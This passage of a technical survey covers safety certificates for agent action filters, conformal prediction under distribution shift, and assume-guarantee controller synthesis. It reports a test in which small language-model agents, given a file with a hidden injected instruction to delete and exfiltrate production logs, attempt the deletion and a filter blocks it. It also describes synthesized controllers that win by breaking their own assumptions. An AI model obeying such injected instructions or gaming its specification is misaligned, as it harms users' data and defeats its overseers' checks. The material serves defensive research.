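With 12,000 logged runs, the method produced a filter with a certified risk of 7.2%. The exact worst-case risk with that filter was 0.9%, so the certified bound was valid but about eight times too high. In 40,000 simulated runs, an adversarial controller entered the block 1.0% of the time, and neither a competent controller nor a random one entered it at a measurable rate.

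Most of that gap is an allowance for limited data. When Baheri and Wei recomputed the same filter's certificate with more data, it fell from 18.9% with 3,000 runs to 2.3% with 120,000. Limited data also makes the filter stricter. It forbade half of all state–action combinations, but would have forbidden only a quarter if the method could have used the observations it discarded.

They then repeated the procedure on 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, 2,500 and 12,000 runs. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the budget every time. It averaged 0.2% with 2,500 runs and 0.8% with 12,000, because more data made the confidence sets smaller, which let the method permit more actions. The certified risk was nearly the same at both sizes.

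### Five filters from the same logs

In the file-system sandbox, Baheri and Wei compared their filter with the plug-in filter and three others. All five used the same 4,000 logged tasks, which contained no dangerous actions. The results are averages over 200 repetitions.

| Filter | How it uses the logs | Certified risk | Harm by an adversarial controller | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
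| Robust | Assumes the worst distribution the data allow | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Bayesian | Combines the data with a prior belief | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Count threshold | Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Plug-in | Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy-specific | Covers only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Four of the filters had the same certificate of zero risk, but an adversarial controller caused harm in every repetition with two of them. The policy-specific certificate explicitly covered only the logging agent, so it did not apply once another controller took over. The plug-in certificate was supposed to cover every controller, and nothing in its output distinguished it from the robust certificate.

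The count threshold avoided harm by forbidding four-fifths of all combinations, including many that could not have led to harm. The robust filter could be much more selective because it used the designer's list of possible outcomes and permitted an unfamiliar call if none of those outcomes could bring the agent closer to harm.

### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei next put seven controllers behind the robust filter without refitting it. One was the scripted agent from the logs. The other six were Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings of randomness. Each controller ran 150 tasks. In 39 of them, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out, an attack called prompt injection. The paper gives full figures for five of the controllers:

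| Controller | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, no randomness | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, no randomness | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, with randomness | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

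None of the seven did harm in any of the 1,050 filtered tasks. Without the filter, the 7-billion-parameter model at zero randomness did harm only when attacked, and the attack worked in 31 of 39 cases. With the filter, the model still tried the injected deletion in all 39 cases, but the filter blocked every attempt. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the filter than without it. It tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and after the filter refused, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

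If a controller causes no harm in 150 tasks, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of harm is below about 2%. The tests are also a weak check on the assumptions, because Baheri and Wei built the sandbox themselves and so could list its outcomes correctly. They also tested only small models as controllers. The certificate would still apply to a more capable agent, but in a real file system that agent might find calls or side effects missing from the designer's list.

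### History dependence and missing outcomes

The certificate relies on the Markov assumption and on a complete list of each call's outcomes. Both concern what happens after a call, but an error in one affects the guarantee very differently from an error in the other.

The Markov assumption fails if the four facts leave out something relevant. For example, deletions might fail more often after another program has used the folder. Let η be the largest L1 distance between the outcome probabilities for two histories that lead to the same state. Baheri and Wei prove that the real risk is at most the certified risk plus Tη/2. They enlarge every confidence set by η, which lets the worst case move an extra η/2 of probability towards harm at each step. Since η/2 is a total variation distance, this is the same Tε term as before. A designer can choose a tolerance for η in advance and reserve Tη/2 of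 the risk budget for it.

No such formula exists for an outcome missing from the list. Every distribution in the confidence sets gives that outcome a probability of zero, so the calculation excludes it. A single omission still invalidates the guarantee even with the amount added for η, because the proof for that addition also requires a complete list.

The sharp break comes partly from how the proof is set up. An unlisted outcome that occurs with probability at most q per call is also a total variation error of at most q. The general bound would therefore cover it with an added term of Tq, if the designer knew a limit on q. For common calls, the designer can estimate a limit from the logs, because an outcome that has not appeared in thousands of observations is probably rare. But *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) points out that no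 amount of data can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. A common workaround is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so that enough observations would almost certainly reveal it. This replaces the assumption that the list is complete with an assumption about rare events, which is easier to state but also hard to check.

### How much history dependence the budget allows

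The term added to the risk bound is useful only if someone can show that η is small. Baheri and Wei do not calculate how small η must be for their examples, but it can be calculated from their published figures.

On the grid, the certified risk is 0.072 and the risk budget is 0.10, which leaves 0.028 for model error. With T = 16, model error adds 8η to the certified risk, so η can be at most 0.0035. A call that works 88% of the time after one history and 87% after another has an η of 0.02. That alone would add 16 percentage points to the certified risk, more than the whole budget.

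Baheri and Wei test the Markov assumption on their logs by checking whether the outcome of a call also depends on the state before the current one. On the grid, the largest difference they measure is 0.14. To estimate the noise, they shuffle the data to remove any real dependence, and the largest difference stays below 0.17 in 95% of shuffles. The measured 0.14 is therefore consistent with no dependence, but also with dependence far above 0.0035. If all of it were real dependence, it would add 112 percentage points to the risk bound and make the bound vacuous.

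The grid satisfies the Markov assumption by construction, so its certificate is sound. No one could have confirmed this from the logs alone, which are all that the designer of a real agent would have. More data would help only slowly, because sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Even with unlimited logs, the certificate could not fall below the true worst-case risk of 0.009, which would leave room for an η of about 0.011. Reducing the noise from 0.17 to 0.011 would take more than 200 times as many observations.

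A clean result at that level would still not be proof. Baheri and Wei write that the test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". It covers only the combinations that occur often enough in the logs, and it looks back only one state, whereas η covers every possible history. When they also took the previous action into account, no combination on the grid had enough data left to test. The test can detect serious mistakes, though. When they removed the confirmation fact from the sandbox's state, it flagged four of the seven combinations it could check.

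The sandbox may be less fragile than the formula suggests. With T = 10, a certificate of zero and a budget of 0.05, the formula allows an η of only 0.01, while the noise level is 0.20. But if the certificate is exactly zero, not just rounded down, no permitted sequence of listed outcomes leads to harm. Changing the probabilities of those outcomes then cannot create risk, so history dependence adds none as long as the list is complete. If a filter blocks every known route to harm, its guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the list being complete, not on the probabilities being accurate.

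### Other bounds for learned models

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, call the same ideas shielding. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield, or safety filter, from a robust Markov decision process, which uses sets of possible transition distributions instead of exact estimates. They prove that the shield permits exactly those controllers that are safe under every distribution in the sets. In their experiments, it met the required level of safety, while filters based on exact estimates often missed it when data were limited. In one slippery version of the game Pacman, the robust method could not produce a filter from small samples because the sets were too large to meet the requirement. A designer would notice this failure before deployment, but would get no such warning of insufficient data from a filter based on exact estimates.

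In larger systems, it is rarely possible to keep a separate count for every state and action. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2024 method checks actions by simulating possible futures in a neural network that has learned how the environment behaves. The guarantee requires a small prediction error in every state, an assumption they call quite strong. In a simulated navigation task, three versions of the method committed between about 9,400 and 13,900 safety violations during training, compared with about 25,000 for a standard method. Checking actions clearly helped, but the experiment did not show that the learned model was accurate enough for the guarantee to apply.

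Robots trained in simulation have the same difficulty. The method *SPiDR*, by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), rests on a proof that a robot's score for unsafe behaviour in reality is at most its score in simulation plus a penalty for the distance between the simulator and reality. Nobody can measure that distance without data from the real robot, so the method estimates it from how much the predictions of varied simulators differ. It kept two real robots within their safety limits. The estimate works best when reality resembles at least some of the simulators. If they all leave out the same effect, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be too small.

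## Statistical coverage under distribution shift

Unlike Baheri and Wei's certificate and the simulator-based methods, conformal prediction does not need a model of how the world responds. It uses a learned predictor's errors on past cases to set a margin for the next case. This works even if the predictor is bad, but it assumes that the next case resembles the past ones, which is false under distribution shift.

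### Ten errors and a margin

Suppose a learned model predicts how far a warehouse robot will travel after it brakes. Engineers make ten test stops that played no part in the model's training and record the size of each prediction error in centimetres:

2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 17, 21

Statisticians call these errors scores and the ten stops calibration data. For a 90% guarantee from n scores, split conformal prediction uses the score whose rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With ten scores, that rank is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the engineers use the tenth smallest score, 21 cm. If the model predicts 150 cm for the next stop, the interval runs from 129 to 171 cm. A robot with 171 cm clear ahead when it brakes can hit something only if the real stopping distance falls outside the interval.

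The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of its values is equally likely. If the ten old errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new one has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest. The interval misses only in that case, so it covers the real distance with probability 10/11, or 90.9%. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. If the brakes wear down between the tests and the next stop, the new error is more likely to be the largest and the argument fails.

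Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data extremely poorly, because large errors produce wide intervals. The engineers would also notice at once if they had too little data, because the interval would become infinite. For example, a 95% guarantee from ten scores would need the eleventh smallest score, which does not exist.

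The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. Even without a shift, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the largest of ten errors is too small to cover 80% of future stops. With 10,000 scores, this variation almost disappears. Coverage can also differ between conditions. If one stop in ten is on a wet floor, coverage of 95% on dry floors and 45% on wet ones still averages 90%.

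### One method, two descriptions

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use a related calibration to decide when a simple, readable model can replace an expensive one. A small classifier examines each input before either model runs and sends it to the simple model if the loss of accuracy is likely to be acceptable. They set the classifier's threshold on about 300 held-out examples. In one setting, they guarantee with 90% confidence that at most 20% of the inputs sent to the simple model suffer an unacceptable loss. In tests on 35 datasets, the real rate exceeded that limit in 8 of 66 cases, roughly what the confidence level allows. They write that "the guarantee formally breaks" if the distribution of inputs changes, although a mild shift may not cause visible violations.

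Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe conformal prediction differently. They define the coverage gap as the promised coverage minus the real coverage, and prove that

coverage gap ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 on the i-th old case. To find dᵢ, we swap that case with the new one and take the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and swapped sequences. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and there is no gap.

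Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary conformal prediction, so the bound also covers the method statisticians already used. Earlier results required exact exchangeability and did not cover small violations. The new theorem turns a void guarantee into one that degrades gracefully, although the robot, its ten errors and its 21 cm margin have not changed. Whether a guarantee degrades gracefully can therefore depend on the theorem rather than the system, and a guarantee may be void only because nobody has yet proved a weaker version.

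A similar argument repairs the routing guarantee. Suppose the simple model receives a fraction c of the inputs, and the cases shift by a total variation distance d. At worst, the shift replaces harmless cases with harmful ones among the inputs sent to the simple model, which raises the rate of harm there by d/c. With c = 66%, the average in the paper's most lenient setting, and d = 0.05, the limit rises from 20% to 27.6%. The guarantee for the drone whose motors were weaker than the wind could not be repaired this way, because that drone would crash.

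### From 90% to 85%

The bound is simpler when all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show that coverage then falls below the promised level by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance limited the rise in wrong deletions for the same reason when the office reorganised its folders. If the promised coverage is 90% and the distance is 0.05, actual coverage is at least 85%. If wet floors went from 10% of the robot's stops to 15%, and coverage on each kind of floor stayed the same, overall coverage would be 87.5%.

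Barber and colleagues' formula is looser in this case. For independent data, a distance of d between an old case and the new one can become 2d − d² when the two are swapped, or 0.0975 here. With ten equal weights the gap could be 8.9 percentage points, which leaves a guarantee of 81%. The formula is more useful when conditions drift and some old cases are less relevant than others. Suppose the engineers have 100 test stops, but the first 50 predate a change of tyres and are at a distance of 0.4 from current conditions. Equal weights allow a gap of 32 points. Giving the first 50 a weight of zero removes the gap and still leaves enough data for a 90% guarantee.

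The engineers have to choose these weights without looking at the data, so they need to know in advance that the tyres matter. A common choice is to give recent cases more weight. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues' weighted method kept coverage near the 90% target through a long period when ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it.

### Why the distance is hard to measure

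Computing these bounds requires knowing the total variation distance, which Correia and Louizos consider impractical to estimate from samples alone. Two samples of precisely measured braking errors will almost never share a value. The event "the error equals one of the values in the old sample" then has a frequency of 100% in the old sample and 0% in the new one, so the distance between the samples is 1 even if the brakes and floors have not changed. Grouping the errors into ranges avoids this, but the estimate then depends on the choice of ranges and misses any shift within them.

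Coverage, though, depends only on whether the new score is below a cutoff. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, therefore bound the loss with a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any interval. This distance is never larger than total variation and can be much smaller. Suppose the old errors were spread evenly over the even numbers of millimetres from 2 to 200, and the new ones over the odd numbers from 1 to 199. The total variation distance is 1, so the total variation bound is vacuous, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.01, so coverage can fall by at most one percentage point.

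Engineers can estimate this distance by comparing the shares of old and new errors below each cutoff. But Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction "debatable", because the correction disappears only if the two distributions become more alike as the amount of data grows. For example, adding more test stops on dry floors does not make the calibration data more similar to data from wet floors.

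Correia and Louizos use optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance that Gracia and colleagues applied to noisy machines. This distance is easy to compute for scores because it only requires sorting them. It bounds the coverage gap averaged over every target level from 0 to 100%. But the average gap can be half a percentage point even when coverage at the 90% level drops by 10 points, if coverage falls short only at that level and those just below it. They also derive bounds for a single level, but these worked less well for their main purpose, finding better weights for the calibration data.

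Both distances normally require outcomes from the new conditions, and engineers who have many of those could recalibrate instead. Correia and Louizos therefore also give a version for classifiers that doesn't need the correct labels. A classifier can compute a score for every possible label, so the correct label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This limits how far the scores can have shifted, though often loosely.

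### Correcting the margin after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid measuring the shift. Their method adjusts the next interval according to whether the last one missed. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working level αₜ, which starts at α and changes after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

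If the working level falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above one, the interval becomes empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. The running total of (α − missₜ), multiplied by λ, is exactly how far the level has moved from its starting point, so it is limited too. Dividing by Tλ gives a bound after T steps:

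|average error − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

| Steps T | Largest deviation, λ = 0.05 | Largest deviation, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | vacuous |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.181 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.018 |

Gibbs and Candès used the smaller λ in their experiments. The bound assumes nothing about the data, so no distribution shift can break it. But it requires that someone observes the real outcome after each step, and that the system can act on an infinite interval, which for the robot would mean not moving. Some robot safety filters already use the method to set their margins.

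### Misses can come together

The bound limits the average error over a long run, so misses can cluster when the danger is greatest. Suppose the robot makes 90 stops on a dry floor without a miss. With λ = 0.05, its working level rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and its intervals shrink until they would cover only 45% of the calibration errors. It then reaches a wet floor where every error is larger than any in the calibration data. The intervals can miss 13 times in a row before the level drops below zero. The overall miss rate is then 13 in 103 stops, or 12.6%, which is well within the bound even though every miss happened on the wet floor.

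Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility with a 90% coverage target. A fixed working level failed badly for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed within the range expected from random misses. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, about two years, so ten consecutive misses would lower the average by only two percentage points. The result is good evidence that the method maintains average coverage over two years, but it reveals little about coverage in the worst week of a crisis.

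Guarantees over shorter periods need more assumptions. The original short-term result required a known amount of shift, a particular kind of random process and a prediction model that is never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these requirements and bounds how far the working level strays from the ideal one. That bound limits the loss of coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the level.

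Tightening the long-run bound can also make individual intervals less reliable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove this for data that do not shift in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. An ideal method would miss with probability exactly 10% at every step. Over 10,000 steps, its expected total is 1,000 misses, but chance typically moves the total by about 30. Adaptive conformal inference with λ = 0.05 is never more than 19 misses from the expected total, but it can keep to this limit only by repeatedly making its intervals wider or narrower than the ideal ones.

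Gui and colleagues show that this drawback is unavoidable for any method whose permitted deviation shrinks faster than 1/√T. If the deviation is allowed to shrink more slowly, a method can satisfy the long-run bound on every sequence and still match ordinary conformal prediction on unchanging data, up to a constant factor. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed λ has the drawback, since its deviation shrinks like 1/T. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that, in a version that adjusts the margin directly, the chance of covering the next case keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%, even on unchanging data. Reducing λ over time can remove these swings, but it loosens the long-run bound.

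### Reachable sets with an allowance for shift

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) train a neural network on simulated runs to predict a machine's whole path from its starting state. They compute every path the network could predict and widen this set by a conformal margin that already allows for a stated amount of distribution shift. If the widened set contains no unsafe state, the probability of harm is at most the probability that the real path leaves the set.

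The score for each simulated run is the largest scaled error along its path, so the margin covers all time steps at once. To allow for a total variation distance of τ, the method adds τ to the target coverage during calibration. An 80% guarantee with τ = 0.15 requires calibration at 95%. A 90% guarantee with the same τ would require 105%, so the method cannot produce a set. A designer who wants a 5% harm limit can therefore allow only for shifts smaller than 0.05.

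Hashemi and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, and on an unstable oscillator. They created each shift by increasing the random noise, then measured how often the error stayed within the margin:

| System | Promise | Shift allowed for | Estimated shift | Coverage with allowance | Coverage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
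| Quadcopter | 70% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 0.21 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The margin achieved its guaranteed coverage in all three tests with the allowance and in none without it. The final reachable sets are wider than the margin alone requires, and for the quadcopter they contained all 10,000 test paths even without the allowance. For the oscillator, however, the set contained 95.9% of paths with the allowance and only 56.5% without it.

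The oscillator also shows how much the effect of a shift depends on the margin. Without the allowance, coverage fell about 21 points below the promised level, almost the estimated distance, so the simple bound was nearly tight. With the allowance, the calibration target was 99.5%, and the same shift lowered coverage by less than 4 points. Even so, misses became about eight times as common, rising from 0.5% to 4.1%.

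Hashemi and colleagues could check that each shift was within the allowance because they had created it and could compare 300,000 simulated runs from each distribution. They acknowledge that τ is usually unknown in advance, and few operators could collect that many real flights to estimate it. The distance is also measured over whole paths, so small errors at each step can add up. By the side-by-side argument used for tool calls, a simulator that is off by 0.5% at each step could be off by as much as 39% over 100 steps, nearly twice the 20% that an 80% promise allows.

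## Guarantees that promise nothing once an assumption fails

A distribution can shift by 0.05 and a brake can be off by 4 m/s², so in those cases we can calculate how much of the guarantee is left. Many requirements on software and hardware have no such scale. An arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection, either lets two parts in at once or it doesn't. Engineers write such requirements as logical statements and can then use reactive synthesis, in which a program builds a controller from the statements automatically. The result is correct by construction, but the statement it satisfies is an implication:

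assumptions → guarantees

### An implication with a false condition

This form is called an assume-guarantee specification. A controller violates it in only one of four cases:

| | Assumptions hold | An assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantees hold** | Correct | Correct |
| **A guarantee fails** | Incorrect | Correct |

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, the controller may stop serving all of them and still meet its specification. Every behaviour counts as correct once the assumption fails, so a synthesis program may choose whichever one gives the smallest circuit.

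### One lock on the bus

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, work through an arbiter for a bus, a connection that several parts of a chip share. (GR(1) is a restricted logical format that makes synthesis fast enough to be practical.) Two components, called masters, can request the bus, and a third party can lock it. The specification has four guarantees:

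1. If master 1 requests the bus, the arbiter eventually grants it access.
2. If master 2 requests the bus, the arbiter eventually grants it access.
3. While the bus is locked, the arbiter grants access to nobody.
4. The arbiter never grants access to both masters at once.

No controller can keep all four if the bus stays locked forever, because a waiting master would then never get access. The specification therefore adds the assumption that the bus is never locked.

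Because the assumption is that the bus is never locked, locking it for a single step makes the assumption false for good, and unlocking it does not restore the guarantee. The arbiter may then ignore every later request or let both masters in together. It could easily still keep guarantee 4, since it can turn one master away even when the bus is locked, but the implication no longer requires any of the four guarantees. The controller may still behave sensibly, as Georgescu and colleagues note, but nothing ensures that the guarantees it happens to keep are the ones that matter for safety.

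### Three repairs

A repair changes the specification so that it allows for what happened and some controller can still satisfy it. Georgescu and colleagues discuss three for the arbiter:

| Repair | New assumption | Guarantees in the new specification |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a guarantee | None | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Weaken the assumption | After any lock, the bus eventually becomes active again | All four |
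| Tie the assumption to grants | The bus is locked only while neither master has access | All four |

An earlier repair method produces the first version, in which the arbiter no longer depends on any assumption but may grant access to a locked bus, because the new specification ignores the lock. In the second version, the arbiter waits for the lock to end and then serves the masters in turn. This keeps every guarantee, but there is no limit on how long a master may have to wait.

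The third repair is much weaker, although it looks just as good. "The bus is locked only while neither master has access" is logically equivalent to guarantee 3, so the specification now assumes one of its own guarantees. Suppose master 1 makes a request and the bus then stays locked forever. If the arbiter respects the lock, the assumption holds and guarantee 1 fails. The arbiter can satisfy the specification only by granting access during the lock, which makes the assumption false and releases the arbiter from all four guarantees.

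### Five case studies

Georgescu and colleagues compare two ways of finding repairs automatically. The simple way deletes the violated assumption and then as few guarantees as possible. Their own method searches for small changes to individual statements. They tried both on five standard examples, each with one recorded violation:

| System | What the assumptions had excluded | Lost by deletion | Lost by small changes |
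|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | The bus is locked | Guarantee 3 | Nothing |
| Lift | All three call buttons are on at once | Nothing | Nothing |
| Traffic light, one road | A car stays put at a green light | The road keeps becoming clear | Nothing |
| Traffic lights, two roads | Waiting cars leave on red | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mine pump | High water and methane occur together | The water rule or the methane rule | Part of the methane rule |

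The second method gave the better repair in all five cases by the paper's own ranking, which puts stronger guarantees first and smaller changes to the assumptions second. For the single traffic light, it kept the assumption that cars move on green, except when police are present. For the arbiter, its final repair combines the "eventually active" assumption with a stricter form of the third repair, in which the bus is locked only while there are no grants and no requests.

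Preferring the smallest change goes against the usual view that weaker assumptions make a system more robust. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one violation is little evidence of what else could happen. A broad change based on it may be wrong, and a second violation could then void a guarantee that a narrower change would have preserved.

The examples are small, with three to seven yes-or-no variables each, and the search is slow. For the mine pump, which has three variables, the search went through 4,571 candidate specifications. The paper therefore recommends preparing repairs in advance for failures that designers can foresee.

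The mine pump result is also worse than the paper reports. The paper's comparison lists all the original guarantees as preserved, but the repaired specification in its appendix weakens the methane rule.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

The controller must switch the pump on one step after the water is high and off one step after methane is present, because a running pump could ignite the gas. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. The repaired specification assumes only that they never occur together while the pump is running. If both are present, it also lets the pump run at the next step, as long as the pump eventually switches off.

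Suppose high water and methane both appear while the pump is off. If the controller leaves it off and both dangers then disappear, the water rule requires the pump to be on at the next step and the methane rule requires it to be off. The controller can avoid this contradiction only by starting the pump at once, while both dangers are present. That makes the new assumption false, so the specification requires nothing more of the controller. Any controller that satisfies the printed specification must therefore start the pump while methane is present. A repair that Georgescu and colleagues worked out by hand earlier in the paper avoids this, because it keeps the methane rule and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

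Researchers have long known about this kind of perverse solution. Bloem and colleagues compare it to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room as long as every door keeps opening. The robot can meet this specification by parking against a door to keep it shut forever.

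One remedy is to let a system break a safety guarantee only after an assumption has failed, so that it cannot break a guarantee now to make an assumption fail later. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) explains that GR(1) synthesis follows this rule. But Bloem and colleagues show that the rule does not help when a guarantee only requires something to happen eventually. A controller that must eventually answer each request can stay silent forever without breaking the guarantee at any particular moment. If the assumptions are that requests keep coming and that no client repeats one before getting an answer, this silence makes them impossible to satisfy. The rule also does not help with the mine pump, whose controller can start the pump without first breaking any guarantee.

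Designers can also check the assumptions before synthesis. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that some environment could satisfy an assumption whatever the system does, so that the system cannot trivially falsify it. In *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), Conner, Luzier and colleagues apply an established test for this to robot controllers. They replace the controller's guarantees with an impossible goal. If the controller can still satisfy the specification, it must be doing so by making an assumption fail. They also inspect each finished controller, because under one way of specifying how a robot retries failed actions, synthesis could produce controllers that met the specification but contained loops from which the robot would never reach its goal.

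A third approach changes the synthesis itself. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, build only controllers that always leave the environment a way to meet its "eventually" assumptions, so the vacuum robot could no longer block the door. The computing time grows with problem size at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis, so there is little reason to accept a controller that wins by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. However, the requirement does not cover assumptions that something never happens, such as the one in the mine pump repair.

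### Robust synthesis

Even a controller that never sabotages its environment may stop working after someone else breaks an assumption. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) shows this with a simpler arbiter that must answer every request at the next step, under the assumption that two clients never make requests at the same time. After a double request, one correct controller never grants anything again. Another grants one of the two requests, discards the other and then continues as normal.

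Their tool, RATSY, produces only controllers that recover. It adds one flag that records each time the environment breaks a safety assumption, and another for each time the controller breaks a safety guarantee. If the environment breaks assumptions only finitely many times, the controller may break guarantees only finitely many times.

This is a form of graceful degradation for properties that either hold or fail, measured by the number of violations instead of a distance. But the guarantee is very weak. A million missed grants after one double request would satisfy it, and a client that made one double request a day forever would remove the limit. Nobody could prove from a log that a controller had broken the guarantee, because any log contains only finitely many errors. In the researchers' simulations, the controllers recovered quickly, often making less than one error per environment error,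 but the guarantee does not include that ratio.

Robustness is also expensive, as RATSY's results for arbiters of different sizes show:

| Clients | Lines of circuit code, ordinary | Lines of circuit code, robust | Synthesis time, ordinary | Synthesis time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 501 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| 5 | 324 | 5,614 | 0.18 s | 11 s |
| 10 | 1,072 | 90,215 | 0.81 s | 58 min |
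| 15 | 2,215 | 6.2 million | 3.3 s | 7.3 h |

Other versions, which Bloem and colleagues review in their 2014 paper, quantify the promise. Some limit the ratio of violated guarantees to violated assumptions. If the limit is 2, three double requests can cause at most six missed grants, so the bound B(*d*) is 2*d*. A *k*-resilient controller keeps all its guarantees through up to *k* violations if a long enough period without violations follows, so *k* is its tolerance.

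Counting violations does not work for assumptions that something will eventually happen. A door that has not opened yet may still open later, so there is no moment at which a violation occurs. Krishna and colleagues instead count how many guarantees survive. Before the vacuum robot starts, they compute a strategy for reaching as many rooms as possible for every set of doors that might keep opening. The robot then estimates from experience which set it faces and increasingly uses the matching strategy. In their tests, it settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps. The proof needs a new assumption, that whatever controls the doors does not respond to the robot's movements in order to thwart it. This is reasonable for ordinary doors but not if an attacker controls them.

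### Safety without a valid guarantee

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) gives a condition under which a system stays safe even though its guarantee is void. The paper's method lets a robot explore without entering an unsafe state. Like Baheri and Wei's certificate, its guarantee requires a complete list of the states each action can lead to. But even if the real next state is missing from the list, the robot stays safe as long as the worst state on the list is always at least as dangerous as the real one.

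Suppose engineers model a robot as braking at 2 to 2.5 m/s², and a mechanic then fits better brakes that achieve 3 m/s². The model is now wrong, so any guarantee that relied on this range is void. But from 2 m/s the robot now stops in 0.67 m, compared with 1 m in the model's worst case, so it is safer than before if stopping distance is all that matters.

To know this, someone has to compare the model with the real brakes. They can then replace the void guarantee with a valid one that assumes only that the robot brakes at 2 m/s² or more. Until then, the operator has no grounds to assume that the real brakes are stronger than the modeled ones, because weaker brakes would also have voided the guarantee. The experiments by Yang and colleagues do not show how often a wrong model errs in the safe direction, since their models always included the real next state.

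Designers can't simply make every model very pessimistic either, because too much pessimism can keep the machine from exploring safe actions. The method also needs an upper limit on how sharply the machine's response can differ between similar situations. In one simulated task, the true value was 1.73. The robot could still explore every state and action that was really safe with an estimate of 1.90, but only about 1% of them with an estimate of 2.00.

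### Whether a void guarantee is honest

A guarantee remains logically true when one of its assumptions fails, because it never covered that case. But the people relying on it are misled if they don't know the assumptions or don't know that one has failed.

The arbiter's specification is misleading even though it states its assumption openly. It assumes that there are no locks, so guarantee 3, which covers locks, applies only when the specification no longer promises anything. Yet anyone who reads the four guarantees would conclude from guarantee 3 that the arbiter handles locks safely. Locks do happen, but the assumption was included to make synthesis possible. Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers often choose assumptions for this reason instead of describing the real environment, and that a failed assumption can then "silently break" most of what the system guaranteed. An unwritten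 assumption, like the tool outcome missing from a designer's list, is even worse because no one would know to look for it.

Someone also has to be able to check the assumption. "The bus is never locked" is easy to check, since the first lock proves it false. The second repair replaces it with "the bus eventually becomes active again". The repaired guarantee covers far more situations, but no observation can refute its new assumption, even if the bus stays locked forever. Exchangeability has a similar problem, because no single new case can show that it is false.

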